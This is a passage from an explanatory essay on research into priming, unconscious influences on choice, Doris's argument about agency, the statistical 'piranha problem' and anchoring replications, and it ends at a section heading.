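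A shopper who followed this rule would be right to say that they chose on quality. Position mattered only because it determined the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks call position a distal, or more remote, cause and the comparison of quality the proximal, or immediate, cause. They compare the shopper to somebody who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

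Asking shoppers about position therefore fails the test of relevance. To show that the real cause was unconscious, Nisbett and Wilson needed shoppers to deny comparing the pairs in sequence, but the shoppers were never asked about this. As a result, nobody knows whether they used the rule. They cannot all have followed it strictly, since some did not choose the rightmost pair. A simple test would be to have half the shoppers start from the right. If the order of comparison matters rather than the pairs' position, those shoppers should favour the leftmost pair.

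Even if the rival account is correct, the shoppers did not know why they had chosen their pair. They knew what standard they were applying, but they believed that their pair was better when all four were the same, and they did not realise that they would have chosen differently if they had looked at the pairs in a different order.

Nisbett and Wilson also claimed that people explain their own behaviour no better than an outside observer could. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people did better than observers. People's reports therefore contain some information that observers lack, though they may still be incomplete.

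### How well people know the cues they use

Research on expert judgement suggests that experts are partly aware of what influences their decisions, and that researchers have often underestimated this awareness. In a 1972 study, 13 stockbrokers rated the importance of several factors in choosing shares. Their ratings correlated at only 0.34 with the weights estimated from a statistical analysis of their choices. This figure may understate the brokers' insight, because each broker gave the ratings only once, after a long series of decisions.

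Harries and colleagues used a more sensitive method in 2000. General practitioners had decided whether to prescribe a drug for each of 130 imaginary patients, using 13 pieces of information such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts, one showing how that doctor had weighted the information and the others showing colleagues' weights. The doctors picked the three charts that seemed closest to their own approach. Their own chart was among the three 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

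That is impressive after ten months, but about half of the doctors failed to recognise their own approach even with three guesses. Lagnado and colleagues got better results in 2006 by asking people, after each of many predictions, how much they had relied on each cue. Their answers closely matched the weights implied by their predictions. All these studies used information that people knew was relevant, so they do not show whether people would notice the influence of an irrelevant word.

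Newell and Shanks extended their case in a book, *Open Minded* (2023), which also challenges the idea that people sometimes decide better without thinking. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract published in the MIT Press Reader, discusses a famous experiment in which students tasted and rated five jams. Their ratings correlated at 0.55 with those of trained experts, but at only 0.11 among students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. One interpretation is that the real reasons for liking a jam are unconscious, so people who try to explain their preferences invent reasons and are then misled by them.

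Newell and Shanks reply that the students' written reasons closely matched their ratings, which suggests that the students could report the immediate basis of their judgement. But this does not show that they knew why they had liked a jam when they first tasted it, because writing down a reason may have changed the rating to match. A better point is that most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have forgotten much of what they had tasted.

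The evidence against "unconscious thought" is stronger. Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported in 2006 that 60 per cent of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25 per cent of those who spent the time thinking about the cars. Other researchers often found no difference. A later experiment with almost 400 people varied the difficulty of the distracting task and the complexity of the choice, among other things. On average, about 60 per cent chose the best option, whether or not they had been distracted.

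### How often priming researchers checked

Most priming experiments could not have shown an unconscious influence, even if every reported effect were real. Of the 862 effects that Dai and colleagues analysed, 84 per cent came from primes that participants could see. Only 38 per cent came from studies with funnelled debriefing, in which researchers ask broad questions and then more specific ones to find out whether participants guessed the purpose. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to tell what participants knew in the other studies, but they consider awareness unlikely because priming effects are subtle.

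Replication Index objects that this assumes what needs to be shown. Visible primes might work through ordinary thought, or because participants try to do what the experimenter seems to want. The objection is correct, and funnelled debriefing only partly answers it. The questions come at the end of the study, when participants may have forgotten what they noticed or not want to admit it.

Some evidence supports Dai and colleagues. The average effect was 0.37 in studies with funnelled debriefing and 0.36 in studies without it. If the effects came mainly from people who had guessed the hypothesis, identifying and excluding those people should have reduced the average. The average was also 0.41 for primes that participants supposedly could not see and 0.36 for visible ones. But all four figures come from the same literature and are likely to be too high for the same reasons, so comparing them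 cannot show that any of the influences was both real and unnoticed.

An experiment has to find an effect as well as measure awareness. In *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation* (2018), a replication, participants looked for dots on a screen while words about being with other people flashed up. Afterwards, they said they recognised 25 per cent of those words, and 28 per cent of words that had not appeared. They apparently could not tell the two kinds apart, which is good evidence that they had not consciously read the primes. But the predicted effect on how fast they completed a later task was small (d = 0.22) and not significant.

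### Arrows that some people could not identify

Masked priming provides much better evidence, because a researcher can test both the effect and awareness thousands of times in the same person. Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, combined many masked priming studies and concluded that information people do not consciously perceive can influence their behaviour. However, this conclusion depends on the original studies' tests of awareness, which often had too few trials to detect a slight ability to see the prime.

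In a classic 2003 experiment, Vorberg and colleagues flashed a small arrow for about 14 milliseconds, followed by a larger arrow that masked it. People identified the direction of the second arrow faster when both pointed the same way, but did no better than chance when asked about the first. In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (2026), Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues repeated the experiment with six people and analysed each person separately.

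In some blocks, participants reported the direction of the second arrow as fast as they could, which measured priming. In others, they reported the direction of the first arrow with time to think, which measured awareness. After an initial session, each person completed at least 3,360 trials of each task. They first had to practise on easy trials until they could do the awareness task perfectly, and some easy trials continued throughout to keep them from giving up.

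All six people showed no priming when the second arrow appeared 12.5 milliseconds after the first, and clear priming at every longer gap. Their awareness of the first arrow varied much more. One person could identify it better than chance at every gap, while another could not at gaps of up to 50 milliseconds. For three of the six, the evidence favoured both priming and no awareness at one or more gaps between 25 and 50 milliseconds.

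Testing awareness and priming separately is not quite enough, though. Suppose somebody identifies 52 per cent of the first arrows correctly, which is not significantly better than chance, but scores 54 per cent on the priming task, which is. The two scores may not differ significantly from each other, in which case they do not show that priming used information missing from awareness. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues therefore scored both tasks on one scale, counting a response in the priming task as correct if it was fast when the arrows agreed or slow when they conflicted. All six people scored higher on priming than on awareness at one or more gaps. For the three with evidence of unconscious priming, this was true at every gap where they had shown priming without being able to identify the first arrow.

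The argument still assumes that the awareness task was at least as good as the priming task at detecting what people had seen, which researchers dispute. For example, participants had to wait more than half a second before reporting the first arrow, so they might have seen it clearly enough to speed up an immediate response but not clearly enough to remember its direction.

Training may also affect how well people do on awareness tasks. In the first session, which gave little practice, the group was at or near chance at the shortest gaps and only slightly better at the longest. After training, the group beat chance at every gap. Some earlier participants who seemed unaware of a prime may not have learned to do the awareness task. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues cannot be sure that training caused the improvement, because some people did well from the start.

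This is fairly good evidence that something a person cannot report can influence what they do, at least in some people and at some gaps. But as with other masked primes, the prime affected only how fast they pressed a key.

### Is the standard fair?

Dewey, in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, a review of Newell and Shanks's *Open Minded*, objects that they make unconscious influences much harder to establish than conscious ones, because they need only one favourable result to call an influence conscious. If people fail to report an influence under nine methods of questioning but report it under a tenth, Newell and Shanks can say that the influence was conscious and the first nine methods were poor. If all ten methods fail, they can still say that an eleventh might succeed.

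Dewey also complains that the book never defines an unconscious mental process. Such a process must involve more than being impossible to report, because decisions depend on the firing of individual neurons, which nobody can report. Newell and Shanks do not explain what would make the process mental. She also accuses them of treating a lack of evidence for unconscious processes as evidence that there are none. Even so, she welcomes the higher standard of evidence, and says researchers should not call a process unconscious until people have failed to report it under favourable conditions.

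The imbalance exists because it is such a strong claim that nobody could report an influence under any conditions. Researchers can make the weaker claim that people could not report it under conditions both sides had agreed were good. One careful study can test that, and a Bayesian analysis can give positive evidence that awareness was absent.

Dewey's objection is more serious when Newell and Shanks infer what people knew in one situation from what they can report in another. A person who learns to identify a masked arrow may not have seen it before training, because practice might improve perception itself. Similarly, someone who recognises an influence when a researcher points it out may not have known about it when they acted.

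### From unnoticed causes to doubts about agency

The philosopher John Doris thinks that unnoticed causes raise a problem about moral responsibility. His main example in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (Doris, 2018), which summarises his 2015 book, is the order of names on a ballot. Candidates listed first can gain several percentage points, but hardly anybody would defend a vote by saying that the candidate's name came first. Suppose you voted for a candidate because you thought you agreed with her, then learned that you would have chosen her rival if his name had been at the top. You would have reason to doubt both that you knew why you voted as you did and that the choice was really yours.

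Doris calls a cause of this kind a defeater. It is a cause of someone's behaviour that they would not accept as a reason for it if they knew about it. His argument runs as follows:

1. People's behaviour sometimes has defeaters among its causes.
2. When a defeater is at work, the person is not exercising morally responsible agency, the kind of control that makes praise and blame appropriate.
3. We are justified in treating an action as an exercise of agency only if we can confidently rule out defeaters.
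4. In general, we cannot confidently rule them out.
5. Therefore, in general, we are not justified in treating people's actions as exercises of agency.

The second premise does not apply to ordinary weakness of will. Doris admits he eats doughnuts against his better judgement, but he knows he wants them because they taste good, and he accepts this as a reason. A defeater bypasses a person's judgement instead of overpowering it. The premise gets much of its support from a common philosophical view that Doris calls reflectivism. On this view, people exercise agency when they reflect on what to do, with an accurate understanding of their own motives, and act accordingly.

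The third premise sets a moral standard. If we punish someone and later discover a defeater, we should be able to say that we did nothing wrong in acting on what we knew. Doris argues that this demand is reasonable and does not require certainty.

For the fourth premise, Doris points out that no one knows how common defeaters are. He also argues that a feeling of control cannot rule them out. Patients with certain brain injuries sincerely invent explanations for their behaviour. One woman with a paralysed arm said she was not moving it because medical students had been prodding her all day. Doris admits that the comparison with healthy people is imperfect, but healthy people also overestimate their control. Most lottery players, for example, prefer to choose their own numbers instead of letting a computer pick at random, although this does not change their chances.

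The same reasoning raises doubts about self-knowledge. If I cannot rule out that the order of names on the ballot decided my vote, I do not seem to know that I chose the candidate because of their policies.

Doris accepts that people are often ignorant about themselves but denies that they therefore lack agency. He rejects reflectivism, the view that agency depends on accurate self-reflection. On his view, people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, even if they do not realise that it does, and they often work out what they value in conversation with others. Someone who says something hurtful to a friend out of cruelty, believing he is only being honest, is still responsible. This account may show that people are responsible for such actions, but it does not show that they know their own motives, since the speaker is wrong about why he spoke.

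### What the argument loses without priming

Doris knew about the failed replications and argues that his case does not depend on any single experiment. He is right about the first premise, because the argument requires only some examples of arbitrary causes, and the evidence for the effect of ballot order comes from real elections, not priming research.

But the ballot-order effect does not show that voters are unaware of what influences them. Doris acknowledges that we cannot tell from election results what individual voters were thinking. Some voters may knowingly take the first name because they don't care who wins, and they might accept that as a reason. Others may read down the list and settle on the first candidate who seems acceptable. Newell and Shanks could explain such a vote as they explain the stockings: the voter correctly reports liking the candidate, and position mattered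 only because it determined whom the voter considered first.

Whether such a voter knows why she voted as she did depends on what "why" means. She may know what she liked about the candidate but have no idea that the order of names may have affected her choice of that candidate over the rival. Doris's argument depends on people not knowing why they chose one option over another, which is compatible with Newell and Shanks's main claim.

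Doris's use of priming studies is more vulnerable. He began a 2015 post on The Brains Blog about his book *Talking to Our Selves* with the staring-eyes study that also impressed Kahneman. People in a university coffee room had paid nearly three times as much per litre of milk when the picture above the honesty box showed eyes as when it showed flowers. A commenter asked how anybody knew that the effect was unconscious. Doris replied that researchers had assumed this without demonstrating it, and that he and others were finding it difficult to design a test.

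The failed replications matter most for the fourth premise. Doris needs the possibility of a defeater to be a serious hypothesis, and he says it is one because many experts, on good evidence, consider it about as likely as the alternatives. Priming studies used to provide much of that evidence, because they suggested that almost any word or picture could be a defeater. Without them, fewer defeaters are known, and people can check for many of those that remain. For example, an election official can vary the order of names from one ballot to the next, and a voter can decide on a candidate before seeing the list.

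Doris replies that he has plenty of other examples and that even small effects can matter. Regular aspirin, for example, reduces the risk of a heart attack, although the correlation is only about 0.02. But researchers need large samples to establish small effects, and most priming studies used small samples. Doris also cannot just replace each failed example with another from the same literature, because the same methods may have produced both.

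Where an effect is well established, its size limits how much doubt it should cause. Suppose a candidate gets 53 of every 100 votes when she is listed first on the ballot, and would get 50 if she were listed lower down. If being listed first never loses her votes, about three of her 53 supporters, or 6 per cent, chose her because of her position, and the other 50 would have voted for her anyway. A supporter who knows nothing else should take that 6 per cent chance seriously, but it is much more likely that the position made no difference to their vote. To justify much more doubt, Doris has to suppose that many other arbitrary influences were acting on the same vote.

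## Could many incidental cues each have a large effect on behaviour?

Most of the dispute over priming concerns the quality of particular experiments. In *The piranha problem*, Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2022) instead test the theory by assuming that the result of the slow-walking experiment is correct and working out what else would have to be true. They argue that a behaviour cannot have many causes that each have a large and consistent effect on it, because the behaviour would then vary far more than it does.

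The name comes from a folk belief that piranhas eat each other, so a tank stocked with many of them soon contains only a few. The statistician Andrew Gelman, one of the paper's six authors, introduced the comparison on his blog in 2017.

### A hundred cues in one corridor

In both New York samples, students who had read old-age words took about 13 per cent longer to walk down the corridor. An effect of that size is not extraordinary by itself, but the theory gives no reason why old-age words should be special. Tosh and colleagues point out that, by the same logic, words about travel should speed people up and words about glue should slow them down. A ringing phone or a newspaper on a nearby table might matter too. Gelman's *Here are just some of the factors that have been published* (2023) lists cues to which researchers have already attributed large effects on attitudes or behaviour, such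 as subliminal images, shark attacks and a chance encounter with a stranger.

Priming researchers believed such cues were everywhere. Bargh (2006), in *What have we been priming all these years*, called priming effects "ubiquitous" and remarked on how easy they were to obtain. He also saw that this raised a problem, and asked how primes interact when many act at once, which one "wins" when they conflict, and which effects are likely to occur in natural surroundings full of other stimuli.

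Tosh and colleagues imagine 100 cues, each able to change walking speed by 13 per cent. Each cue has two equally likely states, one that speeds people up and one that slows them down, and the cues are independent, so the state of one gives no information about the others. Effects that multiply speed are easier to combine as logarithms, because logarithms add. The natural logarithm of 1.13 is about 0.122, so each cue moves the logarithm of walking speed up or down by half of that, 0.061. The variances of independent effects add up, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of cues:

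0.5 × √100 × log 1.13 = 0.61

A change of 0.61 on the log scale multiplies or divides speed by about 1.8. The total roughly follows a normal curve, so speed would differ from its typical value by more than that factor about a third of the time. Someone who typically covered the New York corridor in 7.8 seconds would take more than 14 seconds on about one walk in six. On another one in six, they would take less than about 4.2 seconds, which is a jogging pace. With 400 cues, the factor would be 3.4.

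Times in the New York data varied much less than this. In the first sample, a difference of 0.98 seconds gave a d of 1.04, so the standard deviation within each group was about 0.94 seconds, or 12 per cent of the average time. The hundred cues alone would have produced a spread about five times as wide, and the observed spread also includes the effects of differences in height, fitness and hurry.

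### A limit on correlations

The walking example depends on a guess about the number of cues, and it assumes that their effects multiply. Tosh and colleagues also use a theorem that needs neither assumption. It concerns correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that p cues are uncorrelated with one another, and that each has a correlation of at least τ, positive or negative, with the same outcome. Then

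τ ≤ 1/√p

The proof takes a few steps:

1. Rescale the outcome and every cue to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This leaves the correlations unchanged.
2. If a cue has a negative correlation with the outcome, reverse its sign. Every correlation with the outcome is now positive and at least τ.
3. Add the cues together into a single score. The cues are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to p, and the score has a standard deviation of √p.
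4. The covariance between the score and the outcome is the sum of the separate correlations, which is at least pτ.
5. Divide by the score's standard deviation to get the correlation between the score and the outcome. It is at least pτ/√p, or τ√p.
6. No correlation can be greater than 1, so τ√p ≤ 1, and therefore τ ≤ 1/√p.

The same limit follows from variance. A cue that correlates r with the outcome accounts for r² of the outcome's variance. If the cues are uncorrelated, their shares add up, and the total cannot exceed 100 per cent. Tosh and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. Their contribution was to apply it to groups of studies that each report a large effect.

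For two groups of equal size, the formula r = d/√(d² + 4) converts an effect size into a correlation. The maximum number of uncorrelated cues with the same d is then 1/r², or 1 + 4/d². The table applies this to some of the effect sizes from earlier sections. The last column is based on an illustrative assumption that incidental cues account for 20 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

| d | Origin of the figure | r | Most cues possible | Most cues within 20% of the variation |
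|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | First walking sample | 0.46 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.79 | Second walking sample | 0.37 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.40 | Approximate average for old-age primes in studies published by 2012 | 0.20 | 26 | 5 |
| 0.15 | Average for all behavioural priming after the PET correction | 0.07 | 178 | 35 |
| 0.06 | Large replication of the Donald experiment | 0.03 | 1,112 | 222 |

If old-age words had the effect found in the first sample, at most three other independent cues could affect walking speed as strongly, and the four together would leave almost no variation in speed to be explained by height or hurry. If each effect were d = 0.4, there could be at most 26 independent cues, which is still very few for a theory in which almost any word or object can be a prime. Hundreds of cues could each have an effect of d = 0.06, so the argument does not count against small effects.

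Correlation can miss some forms of dependence, such as when a cue makes behaviour more erratic without changing its average. Tosh and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An evenly balanced yes-or-no choice has one bit of uncertainty, so at most ten independent cues can each supply a tenth of a bit. Each such cue would move the probability of "yes" from about 32 to 68 per cent.

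They give a less convincing example for choices of this kind. In it, 20 cues are each strong enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 62 per cent. If all 20 changed from opposing "yes" to favouring it, the probability would rise from about 1 to 99 per cent, and nobody can predict voters or shoppers that well. But 20 independent cues would all favour "yes" only about one time in a million. In roughly two-thirds of cases the probability would be between 25 and 75 per cent, which is not absurd for people who have no strong preference.

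### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

The 2022 paper describes four ways to avoid the conclusion that walking speed constantly doubles and halves. When Tosh and colleagues published the work in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in January 2025, they added a fifth, that several cues may be the same influence. Accepting any of the five means giving up something that made priming seem important.

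Cues might interfere with one another, making their combined effect vary less than their separate effects suggest. Klatzky and Creswell (2014) proposed a model of priming, based on how the senses combine information, that could produce such interference. In one experiment they describe, people who had smelled an orange opened their hand too wide when they reached for a strawberry. The smell brought the size of an orange to mind, and the brain combined that size with what the eyes saw, giving more weight to the more reliable source. Klatzky and Creswell suggest that words associated with old age similarly lower people's estimate of their own energy, which slows their walking unless other information outweighs the cue.

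In a Carnegie Mellon University article about the model, Creswell said that "we are constantly being primed by our environment." But if cues share a fixed amount of influence, each has less when there are more of them. If an old-age prime changes walking speed by 13 per cent when it has the same weight as one other source of information, adding 99 more cues of equal weight would reduce its effect to about a quarter of 1 per cent. The model therefore avoids large swings in walking speed only by making each cue's effect negligible in ordinary surroundings.

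The theorem rules out 100 independent cues that each have a large *average* effect, however the cues interact. Interactions can reconcile large experimental effects with the theorem only if a cue's effect in one experiment differs from its average effect across the situations people meet in life. Tosh and colleagues give the example of a cue that has an effect of 13 per cent in one study, −18 per cent in another setting and 2 per cent when some unnoticed factor is present. We could learn little about such a cue's usual effect from a single experiment. The replications do not suggest that effects vary like this, since the results of the 52 independent attempts differed from one another no more than would be expected by chance.

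Researchers who appeal to interactions also have to look for the same ones in every study. Gelman criticised Bargh on this point in *Priming Effects Replicate Just Fine, Thanks* (2016). Bargh had cited one paper in which the effect of old-age words depended on self-consciousness and another in which it depended on attitudes to the elderly. Gelman asked why nobody had checked both interactions in all the studies.

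A simpler solution is that the effects are much smaller than researchers reported. If each of the 100 cues changes walking speed by 1 per cent, together they usually change it by no more than about 5 per cent, which is believable. But 1 per cent of the New York walk is less than a tenth of a second. Given the spread of times there, an experiment would need more than 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such an effect. With groups of 15, a significant result might easily be in the wrong direction.

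Perhaps only a few cues have large effects instead. Ten independent cues with effects of 13 per cent each would usually change walking speed by a combined factor of no more than 1.2. The theory would then have to explain why those ten matter and thousands of similar ones do not. Tosh and colleagues doubt that words in a sentence test would be among the five or ten strongest influences on how fast people walk. The proposed mechanism of priming does not explain this difference, because any concept a person associates with speed or slowness should affect walking speed.

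Finally, a few cues could have large effects while a great many others have tiny ones. If the strongest cue changes speed by 13 per cent and each further cue has half the effect, on the log scale, of the one before, even an endless series of cues would usually change speed by only about 7 per cent. This seems the most realistic possibility. If so, almost any new cue that researchers pick will have an effect close to zero, and they need strong evidence before they believe they have found an exception.

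### Rare, brief and overlapping cues

A reader of Gelman's blog objected that thousands of things, including cyanide, gunshots and high-speed crashes, have a huge and predictable effect on whether people die, and asked why the same could not be true of social behaviour. In *More on the piranha problem, the butterfly effect, unintended consequences*, Gelman replied that such causes of death are rare and act immediately, so they are like piranhas "each in their own tank". The cues in priming research, by contrast, are common, and many can act on the same person at once.

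The theorem confirms that rarity makes a difference. The table assumes that each cue is present half the time. If a cue is present a fraction q of the time, the share of variance it accounts for is

r² = q(1 − q)d² / (1 + q(1 − q)d²)

A cue with a d of 1.04 that is present 1 per cent of the time accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variance, so 94 such independent cues can coexist instead of 4. The same arithmetic applies to effects that fade quickly, because a prime that influences someone for five minutes in a sixteen-hour day is active about 0.5 per cent of the time.

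This does not help the theory much, though. If 94 cues are each active 1 per cent of the time, fewer than one is active on average at any moment. But a person reads or hears hundreds of words in five minutes, and according to the theory many of them are primes. Semantic and masked priming fit within the limit more easily, because each prime affects a narrow response for a very short time.

The limit also applies only to cues that affect the same behaviour. Money might affect helpfulness, professors might affect quiz scores and old-age words might affect walking, and the limit would not apply across them. Tosh and colleagues extend the theorem to studies that measure different but closely related outcomes, but the limit loosens quickly as the correlation between outcomes falls. With a d of 1.04, the maximum is 4 cues for a single outcome, 9 for outcomes correlated at 0.99, and about 5,000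 for outcomes correlated at 0.9.

However, Bargh thought that a prime has many effects at the same time, and that the one researchers report depends on what they happened to measure. In one experiment he described, a backpack in the room made people more cooperative and a briefcase made them more competitive. He suspected that the same objects would also influence where people chose to go on holiday. If each prime affects many behaviours, then many primes probably affect each behaviour, and the competition among them becomes worse.

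Correlations between the cues are a more serious limitation of the theorem. If each pair of cues has a correlation of just 0.04, any number of them can each have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, equivalent to a d of 0.4. That could explain why many ordinary features of people's lives are associated with the same behaviour. But most of each feature's association may come from the others that accompany it, and randomly assigning one cue in an experiment removes that contribution.

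If each cue has a large effect of its own, positive correlations between cues make the problem worse, because cues that slow people down then tend to occur together. With correlations of 0.04, the hundred cues, each with a 13 per cent effect, would often change walking speed by a factor of 3.9 instead of 1.8. Only negative correlations would reduce the combined effect, and Tosh and colleagues note that influences on social behaviour are more often positively correlated.

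Overlap between cues helps the theory when several cues are one influence. "Florida" and "wrinkle" may both bring old age to mind, so a person who has read one is hardly affected by the other. A long list of primes might then reduce to a few underlying ideas. Defenders of the theory would have to say what those ideas are and explain why so few of them affect how people walk.

Laboratory effect sizes can also make the limit look stricter than it is in everyday life. The New York students were about the same age and walked down the same empty corridor. Outside the laboratory, people's walking speed varies much more, so a one-second delay is smaller relative to the spread. If the standard deviation were three times as large, a d of 1.04 would become 0.35, and the maximum number of cues would rise from 4 to 34. But most incidental cues were still present in the laboratory. The students differed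 in mood, family and what they had read that morning, and the spread of 0.94 seconds includes any effects of those differences. The estimate that 100 cues would change speed by a factor of 1.8 does not depend on the laboratory spread.

*The piranha and the polypill* (2025), a reply to the published paper, describes a case where several large effects could plausibly coexist. A polypill combines low doses of several drugs, for example to prevent heart attacks. If each of four drugs reduces the risk by a fifth, a risk of 2 per cent falls to 1.6, then 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem because heart attacks are rare and most of the variation in who has one remains unexplained. If half of a population took a drug that cut the risk from 2 to 1.6 per cent, the correlation between taking it and having a heart attack would be only about −0.015, and more than 4,000 such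 correlations could coexist.

According to the reply, the piranha argument assumes a limit on what simple interventions can achieve together, and the theorems do not prove it. This is right, and the assumption may well be wrong in medicine, but it has good support for walking because anyone can measure how much walking speed varies.

The polypill also suggests a direct test of priming. Researchers could combine five cues that supposedly each slow people by 13 per cent. If the effects are separate and multiply, a walk that normally takes 7.3 seconds should take more than 13 seconds. If the cues overlap or dilute one another, the delay should be much shorter.

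### Sensitivity without predictability

Tosh and colleagues suspect that many people believe trivial cues, such as a few words, can have large effects on behaviour by analogy with the butterfly effect, the idea that a tiny disturbance can change the weather far away. But a system can be sensitive to small causes without responding to them predictably.

In *Predictability*, the talk that made the butterfly effect famous, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1972) pointed out that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help cause a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one. So can every other flap by that butterfly and by millions of others. He proposed that small disturbances do not make tornadoes more or less frequent over the years, and at most change the order in which weather events occur.

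Lorenz's evidence came from computer simulations that started from slightly different conditions. Small errors in the broad pattern of the weather doubled in about three days, and errors in finer details, such as the positions of single clouds, doubled within hours. This makes it very hard to forecast the weather on a particular day weeks ahead, but Lorenz thought averages, such as a week's mean temperature, might be predictable further ahead.

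In *The other butterfly effect*, a post that Tosh and colleagues quote at length, Cook (2018) goes further and says that a flap usually has no effect at all, even in a chaotic system. One of Gelman's readers disagreed, arguing that if two worlds differed only in a single flap, their storms would be about as frequent ten years later but in quite different places. That is closer to Lorenz's view, although he left open whether one butterfly's influence could spread so far. On either view, nobody could use a butterfly to produce a tornado.

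Priming researchers compared averages, so they were claiming something much stronger than that people are sensitive to incidental cues. For primed students to be slower on average, the old-age words had to push most of them in the same direction. If the direction of the effect instead depended on countless other details, the words would slow some students and speed up others, and the two groups would have the same average. The words in the neutral sentences would affect the other group in the same way, so the spread of times would also be similar. People could therefore be highly sensitive to trivial events even if every priming experiment found no effect.

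## Why does anchoring survive when stray numbers have no effect?

Anchoring occurs when considering a number pulls a person's later numerical estimate towards it. It resembles behavioural priming in that an irrelevant number precedes a changed judgement, but researchers have reproduced it many times and the effects are large. Some researchers have claimed that merely seeing a number can do the same, but those effects have mostly disappeared in larger samples.

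### Comparing first, then estimating

In the standard task, a person says whether a quantity is more or less than some number, the anchor, and then estimates the quantity. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, give an example from a 1995 paper by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman. Students who were first asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles for its length. The median was 1,500 miles among those asked about 2,000 miles, and 800 among those who had seen no anchor. It is as if people had averaged their own guess with the anchor and given the anchor 60 to 70 per cent of the weight. The true length is about 2,320 miles, so in this case the high anchor improved the estimates.

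Klein and colleagues tested anchoring and 12 other effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), and anchoring replicated with a very large effect. They told participants, truthfully, that the quantity was above or below the anchor, rather than asking them to compare the two. Taken literally, this should have pushed estimates away from the anchor, because learning that a city has more than 200,000 people rules out only the lowest answers. Estimates still moved towards the anchor, perhaps because people assumed that nobody would mention a limit so far from the truth.

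In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effects. The average Hedges' g, a measure almost the same as d, was 0.825 (interval 0.765 to 0.884). They found extensive publication bias, but the effect was still large after they corrected for it. By contrast, the average for behavioural priming fell from 0.37 to as little as 0.15 under one common correction. Anchoring effects also varied widely, and were smaller or absent when the number was random, measured something other than the quantity being estimated, or was merely present.

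### Numbers that are merely present

Incidental anchoring is the claimed effect of a number on people's estimate of a quantity when they never compare the two. *Incidental environmental anchors* (Critcher and Gilovich, 2008) reported this effect in three studies. People thought an American football player was more likely to make a successful tackle when his shirt number was 94 than when it was 54. They also expected to spend more on a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17.

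In the remaining study, 207 people read about a new phone and estimated what percentage of its sales would be in the United States. The average was 58.1 per cent for a phone named P97 and 51.9 for one named P17, a d of 0.30. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this study with 6,826 people, who estimated the percentage of sales in their own region. The averages were 49.9 and 49.0 per cent, a d of 0.04 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09. Even the top of that interval is a shift of about 2 percentage points, compared with 6 in the original.

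Critcher and Gilovich used pencil and paper in case the number keys on a keyboard acted as primes. Klein and colleagues therefore used paper at 11 of their sites, where the 1,112 participants showed no effect either (d = −0.01). If number keys could mask the effect, the number in a phone's name could hardly matter in a shop full of prices.

Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, used Critcher and Gilovich's method in three studies of price estimates. They found no significant incidental anchoring, but they did find strong anchoring with the standard task. This makes it less likely that the incidental effect failed to replicate only because participants were careless or the questions unsuitable. Shanks and colleagues concluded that people have to think explicitly about a number before it affects their estimates.

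The rest of the literature on incidental anchors is weak. An earlier meta-analysis estimated a bias-corrected d of 0.40, but Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) reanalysed much the same studies using only the main test from each, and estimated an effect equivalent to a d of about 0.08. The interval around that estimate runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.31, so without the large replication, this analysis could not rule out the original phone result.

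One of its studies, which had much stronger evidence than the others, used sales records for 1,477 classic cars. Bids were higher when the previous car had sold for more, with a d of about 0.2. But bidders had just been following that price and may have learned something from it about how much the others in the room could spend, whereas a footballer's shirt number gives no such information about his next tackle.

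### Numbers flashed too briefly to read

Thomas Mussweiler and Birte Englich reported in 2005 that even unseen numbers act as anchors. Their participants stared at a string of letters for a minute while thinking about the price of a middle-class car, and a price flashed up ten times, for 33 milliseconds each time. Participants shown a high price apparently gave higher estimates. A year later, Marieke Reitsma-van Rooijen and Dancker Daamen also reported subliminal anchoring, but only among people who had to answer quickly, whereas Mussweiler and Englich had told their participants to take their time.

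Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, tried to resolve the contradiction by repeating both experiments with preregistered plans, and found neither effect. In the first, 165 people saw flashes of either €10,000 or €40,000. Those shown €40,000 gave lower estimates on average (€19,374) than those shown €10,000 (€24,385), although the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect size was d = −0.15, compared with an average of 0.69 in the two original studies.

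Participants who tried to identify the flashed numbers averaged 5.7 right out of ten, slightly better than guessing, so the flashes were not fully subliminal. This weakens the experiment as a test of unseen numbers, but glimpsing the anchor a few times should not have removed its effect unless people who noticed it deliberately corrected for it.

The second replication used shorter flashes (17 milliseconds) and had 170 participants. Among those told to hurry, d was 0.10, compared with 0.87 in the original. The interval reached 0.52, so a moderate effect was still possible on this group's results alone. With both replications pooled, the interval was −0.21 to 0.22. A small effect of unseen numbers remains possible, but there is no good evidence for one.

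### How a comparison could change an estimate

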